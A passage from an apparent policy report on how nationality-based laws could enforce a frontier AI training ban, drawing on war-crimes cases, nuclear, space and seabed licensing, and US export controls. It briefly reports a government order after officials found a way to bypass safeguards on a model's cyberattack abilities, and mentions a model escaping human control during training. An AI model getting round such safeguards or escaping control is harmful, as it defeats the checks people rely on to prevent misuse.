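Van Anraat argued that Dutch courts had no jurisdiction because the Netherlands had played no part in the conflict. The Supreme Court rejected this argument without relying on his nationality. Section 3 of the Dutch War Crimes Act had a separate paragraph for Dutch nationals, but it also applied to "anyone" who violated the laws of war abroad. The court held that the Act gave it universal jurisdiction, so an Iraqi supplier could have faced the same trial. The Chemical Weapons Convention did not apply because it opened for signature five years after his last delivery. Prosecutors relied on older laws of war, including the 1925 Geneva Protocol against poison gas.

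The case therefore gives a training ban limited support. It shows that a court can convict a citizen for a purely commercial contribution to a foreign programme, and it fits MIRI's argument that a few outsiders can matter a great deal to such a programme. But van Anraat's crime was complicity in attacks that had killed people, whereas an unlicensed training run may have harmed nobody. Universal jurisdiction does not cover AI training, so a court would have to rely on the defendant's nationality, which the Dutch judges did not need to do.

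The European Court of Human Rights rejected his complaint that the law was too vague. It held that people in business must take special care to assess the legal risks of their work, taking professional advice if necessary. A company planning a frontier run would find it hard to claim ignorance under that standard.

### Other cases

In 2017, the Court of Appeal in 's-Hertogenbosch convicted another Dutch businessman, Guus Kouwenhoven, of complicity in war crimes in Liberia and of breaking a United Nations arms embargo. It sentenced him to 19 years in prison while he was living in South Africa. The embargo charge is closer to a training ban than any charge in van Anraat's case, because prosecutors had to show that Kouwenhoven had supplied weapons in breach of the embargo but did not have to link each delivery to a victim.

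No reported prosecution appears to have rested only on a clause that extends the chemical weapons ban to citizens abroad. Known cases under the implementing laws mostly concern conduct at home, such as Carol Anne Bond's in Pennsylvania. In 2018 British prosecutors used the 1996 Act to charge two Russians over the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, but did not ask Russia to extradite them because it does not extradite its citizens. The lack of prosecutions under the clauses on citizens abroad alone might mean that these clauses deter people, or only that very few citizens go abroad to make poison gas. It is a poor guide to how often a state would prosecute AI engineers abroad, who would be far more numerous and might see nothing wrong with their work.

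A small drafting mistake can also defeat a prosecution. In 2018 an American court dismissed charges against a Georgia man accused of possessing ricin, because the offence was defined by reference to a government list of toxins and, after an amendment, no longer referred to the part that included ricin. Congress fixed the law in 2019. *Background documents*, by VERTIC, a London group that helps governments write such laws, includes the prosecution as a case study. The Sanders bill would have a government department adjust its compute threshold every year, so its definition of the offence would also need careful drafting.

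### Where a training ban differs

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same prohibitions to everyone. No member may keep a stockpile, so a government that punishes a citizen for making mustard gas abroad is enforcing a rule that it must also follow. A ban on unlicensed training would let licensed developers do what it forbids to others. The UAE could complain that the United States was jailing engineers for work in Abu Dhabi that a licensed company was doing in Texas. India has long made a similar complaint about the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets only five of its members keep nuclear weapons.

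The bans on chemical and biological weapons also depend on the purpose of the work. Most chemicals count as weapons only if somebody intends to use them as such, and section 175 requires that the germ or toxin be "for use as a weapon". A ban on frontier training would make a run illegal because of its size, whatever its purpose. The test-ban treaty is a closer comparison, because it prohibits "any other nuclear explosion" as well as weapons tests. It would stop even peaceful projects, such as the canals that engineers once hoped to dig with nuclear explosives.

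A treaty's clause on nationals matters more when fewer states have joined. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, and the United Nations disarmament office's *About the Biological Weapons Convention* lists 187. A chemist who wants to avoid the chemical weapons ban therefore has very few countries to choose from. In member states, the local police already have a duty to stop her, and the treaty obliges members to give one another legal assistance. If only a few states joined a training ban, its clause on nationals would be the main rule for people abroad, and host states that had not joined would have no duty to hand over suspects or training logs.

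The difference could be smaller if the main AI powers joined the agreement. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that the NATO countries and China sign while some less capable states stay outside, but thinks it more likely that every state able to host frontier development would join under pressure from the others. In that case the clause on nationals would be a backup, as it is for chemical weapons.

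The UN Security Council can also bind states that never joined the weapons treaties. Its Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every UN member to prohibit private groups and individuals from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution on frontier AI training would oblige the UAE to act on its own territory. Any of the Council's five permanent members, including the United States and China, could veto it.

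Finally, the forbidden act would change over time. A nerve agent that was illegal in 1997 is still illegal, but Finke expects members to raise the compute limit in stages as AI safety improves. An engineer could then face trial for a run that had since become legal. In van Anraat's case, the Dutch appeal court compared successive versions of the war crimes law and applied one that was milder than the law in force when he made his deliveries. A defendant in a European court might use the same principle to ask for the newer, higher limit. Legislators could prevent this by specifying that the limit in force on the day the run began applies, though some constitutions guarantee defendants the milder law.

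## Which licensing laws already follow citizens and companies abroad?

US citizens already need their government's permission to help produce nuclear material, launch a rocket or mine the deep seabed outside the United States. The nuclear law is the closest model for a training ban because it covers paid advice as well as direct work, and a US citizen has gone to prison for violating it. The space law usually leaves the licensing of foreign subsidiaries to the country where they launch. The United States is using the seabed law to consider mining applications in an area that a treaty places under an international authority, and an exclusive international AI developer could face a similar challenge.

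### Producing nuclear material abroad

Section 57(b) of the Atomic Energy Act (official text on GovInfo) makes it unlawful for any person to "directly or indirectly engage or participate" in developing or producing special nuclear material outside the United States without authorisation. Stony Brook University's *Nuclear Export Control Regulations* defines this material as plutonium, uranium-233 or uranium enriched above its natural level. Ordinary power reactors create plutonium in their fuel as they run, so the law applies to engineers working on civilian power stations as well as those working on weapons programmes.

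The statute overcomes the presumption against extraterritoriality because it expressly refers to production "outside of the United States". Read literally, though, "any person" would include a French engineer at a French reactor. The Energy Department's regulations, known as Part 810, exclude her because they apply only to persons subject to US jurisdiction. Drafters of a training ban would do better to specify in the statute both where it applies and to whom, since the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

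Part 810 applies to Americans "regardless of where the activities take place", according to the Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions*. On that wording, an American who has worked for a Chinese reactor company for years still needs US authorisation. The rules may also cover what foreigners and foreign companies do inside the United States.

Part 810, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, defines assistance to include instruction, skills, training, working knowledge and consulting. A training ban with similar wording would apply to an engineer in San Francisco who fixed a foreign developer's code over a video call. Part 810 exempts publicly available information and the results of fundamental research. Without a similar exemption, a training ban could make it a crime to publish a paper on faster training methods.

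### General and specific authorisation

The Energy Department gives a general authorisation for ordinary reactor work in countries on a published list. People can rely on it without applying, but they must report what they do. An American may therefore help to run a power reactor in the UAE, which is on the list, but needs a specific authorisation for the same work in China, which is not. Enrichment, the reprocessing of spent fuel and other sensitive work need specific authorisation in every country.

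To grant a specific authorisation, the Secretary of Energy must determine that the activity "will not be inimical to the interest of the United States" (statute text on CustomsMobile). The State Department must agree, and the Secretary must consult the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the departments of Commerce and Defense. Part 810 also lists factors to consider, including whether the receiving country accepts international nuclear inspections and whether it could get comparable help elsewhere.

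A training ban could adopt the same structure, with the agreement's member states as the published list. An American could then join a licensed run in a member state without asking the US government, and would need individual permission only in non-member states. The factor about comparable help would also be useful, because refusing permission achieves little if the foreign developer can easily hire someone else. Refusal would achieve a great deal if MIRI is right that few people can advance frontier AI.

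The "not inimical" test is too loose for an agreement in which states must trust one another's licences. It lets the US government weigh almost anything, often out of public view. Between late 2017 and early 2019, the US Department of Energy approved seven applications to share nuclear technology with Saudi Arabia, which the public learned of only in 2019. If a training agreement used this test, the United States could license American work in a friendly non-member state while other members refused licences to their own engineers. Members would need to agree on a stricter test, or agree not to license any training runs in non-member states.

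### Foreign subsidiaries and penalties under Part 810

Part 810 covers subsidiaries, contractors and licensees under the direction or control of a person subject to the rules. The 1986 version already did so, as a side-by-side comparison by the Department of Energy shows. Another paragraph makes people under US jurisdiction responsible for their foreign subsidiaries "to the extent" that they control the subsidiaries' activities.

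This provision gives the government a defendant it can easily reach. If an American company's Emirati subsidiary began an unlicensed training run, a ban with the same wording would let prosecutors charge the parent in California. They would have to show that the parent controlled the run, which is simple when the parent owns every share and appoints every director. Control would be harder to prove in a joint venture where the American company held 40 per cent and supplied some of the engineers.

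A wilful violation of section 57(b) can bring up to ten years in prison, or a life sentence if the defendant intended to harm the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. Congress added civil fines in 2018. The word "wilful" protects people who did not know that their work was illegal, and it would protect junior engineers in the same way if a training ban included it.

### The prosecution of Allen Ho

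Szuhsiung "Allen" Ho, a US citizen born in Taiwan, owned Energy Technology International, a Delaware consulting company. He gave technical help to the state-owned China General Nuclear Power Company and recruited American experts to speed up its work on reactor components. According to Federal Times (2017), he did this for 20 years without the required authorisation.

A grand jury indicted Ho, his company and the Chinese company in April 2016. He pleaded guilty in January 2017 to conspiring to take part in producing special nuclear material abroad without authorisation. That August a judge sentenced him to two years in prison, a year of supervision and a $20,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Tennessee (2017).

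Ho's case shows why the wording of the main offence matters. Section 57(b) covers production in China, so agreeing in the United States to help with it was a crime. If a ban said only "no person may train", prosecutors probably could not bring such a conspiracy charge over training abroad.

The case is weaker evidence about Americans who have emigrated, because Ho recruited experts in the United States and agents could arrest him there. No reported prosecution under section 57(b) appears to involve an American who lived and worked entirely abroad. The Chinese company does not appear to have stood trial.

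CNN (2017) called the case a rare instance of its kind. Such cases may be rare because large reactor builders, which need other US licences and government support, mostly obey the law. But Ho worked without authorisation for about two decades, which suggests that individual consultants are much harder to detect. Under a training ban, the major developers would probably apply for licences while a few experienced engineers advised foreign projects unnoticed.

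### Launching rockets from other countries

Under section 50904 of title 51 of the US Code, anyone who launches a rocket from the United States needs a licence, and American citizens and companies need one to launch from anywhere in the world. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues these licences and must find that the launch is consistent with public health and safety, the safety of property, and the country's national security and foreign policy interests.

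US launch licensing law treats a foreign company as a US citizen if Americans hold a controlling interest in it. The FAA presumes that owning 51 per cent of the shares gives control, though the company can argue otherwise. The licence rules for such a company depend on where it launches and on whether the United States has an agreement with another government.

| Who launches | In the United States | In a foreign country | On the high seas |
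|---|---|---|---|
| American citizen or company | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| Foreign company that Americans control | Licence | Licence only if the host country has agreed that the United States has jurisdiction | Licence, unless a foreign country has agreed with the United States to take jurisdiction |
| Other foreign company | Licence | No US licence | No US licence |

These rules avoid a conflict with the host country by requiring its consent before American licensing applies to a company formed there. But they leave a gap that would be hard to accept in a training ban. If a ban followed the space law, the Emirati subsidiary of a California company could train a frontier model without a US licence until the UAE agreed to US licensing, and a non-member state that wanted the work would have no reason to agree.

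The space law also requires a licence only from whoever launches the rocket or operates the launch site, so an American engineer working for a foreign company would apparently not need her own. That makes sense for the space industry, where the operator is easy to identify and hold responsible, but a similar rule for AI training would leave out most of the people MIRI worries about. Section 57(b), which bans indirect participation, is the better model on this point.

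Two governments can license the same activity when the host country cooperates. Rocket Lab, based in California, launches from the Mahia Peninsula in New Zealand. It obtains FAA licences for those launches, and New Zealand's 2017 space law also applies to them. An American developer training in another member state could likewise work under two licences.

Governments have a financial reason to supervise satellite launches. Under a 1972 convention, a country that launches a satellite, or arranges its launch, must pay for damage the satellite causes on the ground anywhere in the world. No treaty makes a country pay for damage done by an AI model its citizens trained abroad.

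In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission refused Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, a licence to operate four very small satellites because other operators might not be able to track them. Swarm had them launched on an Indian rocket in January 2018 anyway. It paid a $900,000 penalty and accepted closer supervision, then obtained licences for later satellites. The Commission had leverage because Swarm needed its permission to do business in future. It could also easily find out about the launch because rocket launches are public, whereas a training run inside a foreign data centre may not be.

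### Two legal systems for the deep seabed

The Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 forbids US citizens to explore or mine the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction without a licence or permit. This includes the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico, where lumps of rock on the Pacific floor contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. The Act counts a foreign company controlled by Americans as a US citizen. No host country has a claim to these areas, so Congress did not need the exceptions it wrote for space launches.

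The law relies on the nationality principle almost alone. In it, the United States disclaims any sovereignty or exclusive rights over the seabed and asserts power over its own citizens and ships, and over foreigners already subject to its jurisdiction. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), better known for weather forecasts, runs the licensing system. It first certifies that an applicant has the money and technology for the project. Before issuing a permit, it must also find that the mining would not:

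- unreasonably interfere with other countries' freedoms on the high seas
- conflict with a treaty in force for the United States
- risk a breach of the peace involving armed conflict
- significantly harm the environment
- unduly endanger life or property at sea

Congress intended the Act as a temporary measure while governments negotiated the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. It allowed Americans to mine under a licence from another country with similar rules, and in the 1980s the United States recognised several allies' licensing systems. Those allies later joined the Convention, but the United States has not.

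The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea calls the international seabed "the Area" and declares its minerals the common heritage of humankind. A company may work there only with a contract from the International Seabed Authority and the sponsorship of a member state, which must ensure that the company follows the rules. The United States maintains that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, open to its citizens under American law. The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) describes unilateral American mining as arguably a violation of customary international law.

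### The Metals Company's applications

The Metals Company is incorporated in Canada. Its subsidiaries Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining (TOML) obtained exploration contracts from the International Seabed Authority in 2011 and 2012. Each contract covers about 75,000 square kilometres, according to Mondaq's *Deepsea Mining Companies Bring Landmark Claims Against The International Seabed Authority*. The contracts do not permit commercial mining. The Authority has been drafting rules for commercial mining since 2014 and has not finished them.

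In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up seabed mining permits, including permits for international waters. Within a week The Metals Company USA, a subsidiary formed under American law, applied to NOAA. NOAA simplified its procedures in January 2026, and the next day the subsidiary filed a combined application to mine about 65,000 square kilometres instead of 25,000, partly in areas where its sister companies hold contracts with the International Seabed Authority.

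Only a US citizen or company can obtain an American permit. The Canadian parent met that condition by using an American subsidiary. If a training ban applied only to companies formed in member states, a developer could avoid it just as easily by forming a subsidiary elsewhere.

### How the Authority responded

The Authority has no contract with the American subsidiary or the Canadian parent, so in July 2025 the Council of the International Seabed Authority (2025) ordered an inquiry into existing contractors at risk of breaching their contracts. It asked its Legal and Technical Commission, a body of experts, to look closely at "direct or indirect actions" that might conflict with the Convention. It also urged sponsoring states to report non-compliance and what they had done about it.

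All 21 contractors replied that nothing had put them at risk of a breach, and NORI added that the inquiry was unlawful. In March 2026 the Commission selected two contractors, NORI and TOML, for further questions. It asked NORI whether it had done anything, directly or indirectly, that might help someone appropriate the seabed outside the Convention, and whether it had shared exploration data with anyone outside its contract, according to *Case concerning an inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), an order of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS).

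The question about data would matter most for AI. The Metals Company's *NOAA Determines TMC USA's Consolidated Deep-Seabed Mining Application is in Substantial Compliance* (2026) says that the American application draws on more than a decade of studies by the company and its partners. Some of that work presumably took place under the Authority's contracts. An international AI project would face a similar risk if a contractor learned how to train a frontier model while working on the project, then used that knowledge through a sister company in a non-member state.

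NORI and TOML sued the Authority in June, saying that it had not told them the basis for the inquiry or given them a fair chance to respond. In interim orders on 18 July, the judges of the tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber unanimously required the Authority to follow due process and explain its procedures and questions (ITLOS, *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry*, 2026). They did not suspend the inquiry, as Hong (2026) notes in *Before Exploitation Begins*, and they have not yet decided whether the Authority broke any rule, though The Metals Company welcomed the orders as a victory. The judges also observed that a contractor has no independent title to the minerals and may do only what the Convention and its contract allow.

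The same month, the Authority's Council extended NORI's exploration contract for five years, according to the Pacific news agency PINA. The Authority had promised the judges that it would keep the extension separate from the inquiry. Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports that the Council also delayed the mining rules again. So a year after the inquiry began, NORI had a renewed contract while its parent was seeking an American permit, and the Authority still could not offer that parent a lawful way to mine.

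### The applications in November 2026

NOAA has not yet issued a permit for commercial mining. In May it certified an application by The Metals Company USA to explore a separate area of about 122,000 square kilometres (Investing News Network, *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License*, 2026). Certification only allows NOAA to begin an environmental review, despite the article's title. Conservation groups sued on 30 September over the certification of an exploration application by the company, saying that NOAA kept the relevant documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

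NOAA expects to decide by mid-December whether to certify the larger combined application. According to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026), certification would again lead to an environmental review and more public comments before a decision on the permit. The company expects the whole process to end by March 2027. NOAA's Erik Noble was more cautious at an industry conference in Japan, promising the first commercial permit within 12 months.

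### What the Authority's members could do

Article 139 of the Convention requires member states to ensure that their nationals, and companies that they or their nationals effectively control, follow its rules on seabed activities. This is broader than the clauses on nationals in weapons treaties, which leave out companies. The Metals Company is Canadian. Its partners include Allseas, a Swiss-based offshore engineering company that owns the mining ship, and Pacific Metals, a Japanese smelter that has processed a trial batch of The Metals Company's nodules. Canada, Switzerland and Japan are all members of the Convention.

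No member state appears to have fined or prosecuted a company for supporting the American applications. This may be because nobody has mined anything yet, and because the Convention's enforcement relies mainly on sponsoring states, and neither Canada, Switzerland nor Japan sponsors the American subsidiary. The Council's 2025 decision addressed sponsors and did not mention the home states of parent companies and suppliers. According to Ekolist.cz's *Greenpeace*, a Czech report on the July meeting, 46 states favour a moratorium on deep-sea mining. Greenpeace wants individual members to act against the companies involved.

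Members that wanted to act would need laws at home. Britain's Deep Sea Mining Act 1981, as amended in 2014, forbids UK nationals and British companies to explore or mine the deep seabed without a British licence. It could apply to a British company that mined under an American permit, though perhaps not to one that only supplied equipment.

Members could also refuse the minerals. Under Article 137, nobody may acquire rights to minerals from the Area except under the Convention, and states must not recognise claims made outside it. Refusal could hurt The Metals Company, which is still looking for processing plants and may use existing ones overseas. If Japan closed its smelters to these nodules, the company would have to build a plant in the United States or find a country willing to ignore the rule.

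### A rival licence for frontier training

An exclusive international developer could face the same challenge. Suppose the United States and its allies agreed that only their joint project could train frontier models, and the UAE stayed outside the agreement. The UAE could pass its own licensing law and approve a training run by an American company's Emirati subsidiary. The UAE's legal position would be stronger than the American position on the seabed, because the data centre would be on Emirati territory and no customary rule forbids frontier training.

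The members would keep their authority over the American parent, the American engineers and any European company that supplied the run. An Emirati licence would be no defence in an American court if the US statute clearly applied abroad. But the seabed dispute suggests that this authority has little effect until members have passed the laws and are willing to use them. It also suggests that a treaty should put the duty on every member whose nationals own, staff or supply an outside project. If only sponsors had duties, a company could avoid them by working through a subsidiary that no member sponsored.

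The joint project could also use its contracts, since under Forethought's plan it would hire AI companies to do the work. The Authority's standard clauses bind a contractor and those who work for it, but the disputed application came from a sister company. A contract for frontier training could instead bind the whole corporate group, require the return of code and data, and end automatically if any affiliate sought a licence from a non-member state. It should also set out in advance how an inquiry would work, since the Authority spent months in 2026 arguing over how it could question two contractors.

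The members would also have to consider what to offer companies in return. The Metals Company turned to Washington after years of waiting for mining rules that the Authority had not finished. Some companies would leave any strict system, but a system with no date, no test and no way to apply gives them a defensible reason to leave. A training monopoly could reduce the incentive to leave by giving outside companies a share of the work or of the resulting models. A complete ban on superintelligence could not offer them that, so it would depend more on penalties.

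## What have export controls and investment rules on US persons achieved?

In October 2022 an American rule about Chinese chip factories led companies to pull their US engineers off the work within days. This is the best evidence that a law based on nationality can quickly take skilled people out of foreign projects, but the evidence is much weaker that losing them did the projects lasting damage. No export or investment rule in force in December 2026 would by itself forbid an American to join an unlicensed frontier training run in Abu Dhabi, unless the work had a link to weapons, to certain countries' military intelligence or to Chinese chip-making.

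### How export controls came to cover people

Export controls began with goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover commercial goods, software and technology with possible military uses. The regulations apply to any computer chip that is in the United States or was made there. Under foreign-direct-product rules, they also apply to many chips made abroad with certain American technology or equipment. The controls still apply when a chip changes hands, whatever the new owner's nationality.

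But an American could still help a foreign missile programme with parts and software that had no American origin. BIS deals with that case in section 744.6 of the regulations, which restricts what US persons may do. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Restrictions on certain activities of U.S. persons* (2011) shows that the section then covered only nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons.

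The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave these limits a firmer basis. Section 1753 directs the president to control such weapons-related activities by US persons "wherever they are located", according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Update on Restrictions on U.S. Persons Activities Under the Biden Administration*. That phrase would overcome the presumption against extraterritoriality. In March 2021 BIS widened the restrictions and defined what counts as support, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Don't Forget Expansion Under US Export Controls of Restrictions on US Persons*. The section now also covers work for the military intelligence services of China, Russia and several other countries.

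### Who is a US person, and what counts as support?

The definition of a "US person" covers citizens, permanent residents and certain refugees and other protected people, wherever they are. It also covers companies organised in the United States, including their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the country. A French engineer without a US residence card is therefore a US person while she works in San Francisco, but not after she flies home. A subsidiary formed under Emirati law is not a US person, though Senator Hawley's bill on AI work with China would count such companies as US persons.

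*Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its current regulations, bars US persons from supporting the design, production, operation or repair of the listed weapons without a BIS licence. Support includes shipping foreign-made parts between foreign countries and arranging such shipments. It also includes "performing any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" the forbidden use, such as financing or negotiating. An engineer's salaried job, a consultant's advice and a banker's loan could all count as support.

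The word "know" narrows the rule considerably. Under the regulations, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a person can't avoid the licence requirement by refusing to look. A cleaner in a missile factory might know what the factory makes, but a programmer who writes general-purpose software for a company with a secret military customer might not know about that customer. BIS says it will refuse a licence for support that would make a material contribution to a weapons programme. Wilful violations of the export rules can bring up to 20 years in prison.

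Like the nuclear rules on assistance, this wording would cover almost everyone who contributed to a training run. But BIS could not easily add frontier training to the list on its own authority, because section 1753 concerns weapons and military intelligence. Unless Congress amended the Act, BIS would have to argue that training a very capable model might contribute to one of those uses. It made a similar argument about computer chips in 2022.

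### The October 2022 rule on Chinese chip plants

Section 744.6 lets BIS inform US persons, individually or through a published notice, that an activity "could involve" support for weapons and therefore needs a licence. In October 2022 BIS used this power to tell all US persons that they needed a licence to ship foreign-made items to Chinese plants that made advanced chips, to arrange such shipments, or to service the equipment there. Its stated concern was that advanced chips help China develop weapons.

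The rule reached Americans who worked for foreign companies with foreign machines. ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, told its US staff on 12 October to stop serving customers in China until further notice. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the same day that the American toolmakers KLA and Lam Research had suspended support for equipment at Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of flash memory. Those two companies were also subject to the new controls on American equipment, so their withdrawal is weaker evidence than ASML's instruction that the rule on US persons had an effect.

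Chinese companies also reacted. Later that month, the *Financial Times* reported that YMTC had asked American employees in core technical posts to leave. Naura, a Chinese maker of chip equipment, reportedly told its American engineers to stop taking part in development work. YMTC's chief executive, Simon Yang, had also stepped down, but his departure was reported before the rule, so it is weak evidence of the rule's effect.

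These reports rest on internal memos and unnamed sources, and none gives a reliable total of people who left. The *Journal* found at least 43 American citizens in senior posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies.

Some Americans at Chinese chip companies had to choose between their job and their US citizenship. Gerald Yin founded Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), a Shanghai toolmaker, after a long career in Silicon Valley. Its earlier annual reports listed him as American, and the one published in April 2025 listed him as Chinese. The reports give no reason for the change, so the link to the rule on US persons is an inference, but a strong one, because an American who authorised shipments of AMEC's machines to an advanced Chinese plant could have needed a licence for each. Yin remained chairman, so the rule appears to have led him to give up his US citizenship without removing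 him from AMEC.

Many companies reacted as if the rule were broader than its text. It never forbade Americans to work for a Chinese chip company. The current version applies to people who authorise a shipment, deliver it or service the equipment, and it exempts clerical work and published research. Whole groups of staff stopped work, perhaps because lawyers advising companies in the first week had little reason to risk a violation. A training ban with severe penalties would probably have the same early effect on engineers whose work fell near the edge of the ban's definition.

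It is hard to measure how the departures affected Chinese chip-making, because the rule came with bans on exporting advanced chips and chip-making equipment. ASML said at the time that it could keep shipping its less advanced machines from the Netherlands, and its Dutch engineers could do work that its American ones could not. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese company SMIC, the kind of chip the controls were meant to keep China from making. Losing American staff may have slowed SMIC and its suppliers, but it did not stop them.

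### The exemption for allied companies

BIS revised the rule a year later in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). American citizens and residents no longer need a licence under the chip-plant provisions when they work for a company headquartered in the United States or a listed friendly country, unless a Chinese owner has a majority. An American technician at ASML could go back to servicing Chinese customers if Dutch law allowed it. BIS said it wanted to avoid "unduly undermining the ability of U.S. persons to work for" American and allied companies, as quoted in Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

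The exemption depends on the employer in each job. A freelance engineer may service a Chinese plant's machines for a Dutch company without a licence, but needs one to do the same work for a company based in a country not on the list.

The 2023 exemption made sense because the Netherlands and Japan had by then adopted their own controls on chip-making equipment. A training agreement could likewise exempt work for members' companies, much as the nuclear rules use a list of approved countries. Both the 2022 restrictions and the exemption appear to remain in force as of December 2026, since the latest changes to the export rules concern chips and data centres.

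### The control on model weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published a much broader rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for 18 allies and others. It was also the first American export control on model weights. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), it covered only the most advanced closed-weight models, whose developers do not publish the weights. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations of training compute.

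The rule included a foreign-direct-product provision for model weights, in section 734.9(l). Nearly all advanced AI chips depend on American technology, so a model trained abroad on them could come under American export law even if every engineer was foreign and no American company took part. A rule based on nationality could not have reached such a model. The provision resembled the logic the United States already applied to chips from Taiwanese factories, but extended it to what the chips produce.

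The control applied only to moving weights, though, not to creating them. An Emirati developer could have trained a model in Abu Dhabi and used it there without exporting anything. It would have needed permission to send the weights to another country, or perhaps to give them to a new user in the UAE. Like a rule on market access, the control might have discouraged commercial developers, but it would have come too late if a model escaped human control during training.

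Companies never had to comply with the main requirements of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS announced in May 2025, two days before they took effect, that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). BIS formally removed the control on weights and the related foreign-direct-product provision on 19 November 2026. The equivalent provision for advanced chips remains in force and applies worldwide, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

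### The May 2025 guidance on training models

On the day it abandoned the Diffusion Rule, BIS issued guidance that deals directly with Americans who help to train AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists three activities that may need a licence:

- supplying advanced chips to a cloud company, anywhere, that will use them to train models for clients headquartered in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo
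- changing the use of chips already abroad so that they train models for such clients
- as a US person, providing support or doing any job that may assist the training of models for such clients

WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) describes the condition for the third activity as knowledge that the work may assist such training. The statement itself also requires, for all three activities, knowledge that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Knowing that the client is a Chinese company is therefore a reason to investigate, but does not by itself create the licence requirement. An American who tuned a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer would probably be safe, while one who trained a general-purpose model for a company with known military clients would be taking a serious risk.

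The statement has no compute threshold, so it could apply to small models as well as frontier ones. It also warns foreign companies that the government may put them on the Entity List for training models for such uses, even if they have broken no American rule. Listing cuts a company off from American technology, so the threat could work against a developer outside American jurisdiction, as long as it needed American chips or software.

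No public prosecution appears to have relied on the third activity. BIS does not seem to have withdrawn the statement, and section 744.6 still provides its legal basis, so US persons should assume it applies.

### The order to Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to keep foreigners from using American AI models. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter telling it to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including people inside the United States and its own non-citizen employees, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone, and did so that night. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping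 US Order* (2026).

Anthropic said officials had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards that stopped Fable 5's users from using the underlying model's cyberattack abilities. The company thought the weakness was narrow and that competitors' models had it too.

The government did not publish the letter or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the 2018 Act as the most likely basis. The Act allows the Commerce Department to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had sent such letters fairly regularly to chip and equipment makers about particular Chinese customers, but no publicly known letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

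The order shows how fast the government can act against a domestic developer. No inspector had to enter a data centre and no court had to rule first. It worked because Anthropic's headquarters, staff and assets were in the United States. An Emirati developer that received the same order could ignore it if it was willing to lose American suppliers. The order applied to using a finished model and did not stop Anthropic from training another.

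BIS could send the same kind of letter to an American working abroad, because section 744.6 allows it to notify US persons individually that they need a licence. If officials learned that an engineer was about to join an unlicensed run in Abu Dhabi, they could tell her that the work might contribute to weapons development, and she could no longer claim ignorance. She could argue that the link to weapons was speculative, but the 2018 Act limits the usual ways of challenging such decisions in court.

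Nationality restrictions can also push people out of the country that imposes them. Kahn reported that the AI researcher Gary Marcus predicted the order would lead many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to return to China. No figures have appeared to support or refute this. The restriction on Anthropic evidently did not last, since 9to5Mac reported that the company released an upgraded Fable 5.1 on 1 September.

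### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

Until 2026 the clearest gap in the chip controls was that Chinese companies, which could not buy the best American chips, could apparently rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore. BIS had once advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

BIS changed course with section 744.24, in force since 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or an embargoed country. The limit is 12 million units on BIS's scale of chip performance, or about 750 Nvidia H100 chips according to a TechCrunch calculation quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).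 At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 750 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days but would need more than four years to reach 10²⁶. The limit is therefore low enough to affect training runs that only the strictest proposed bans would cover.

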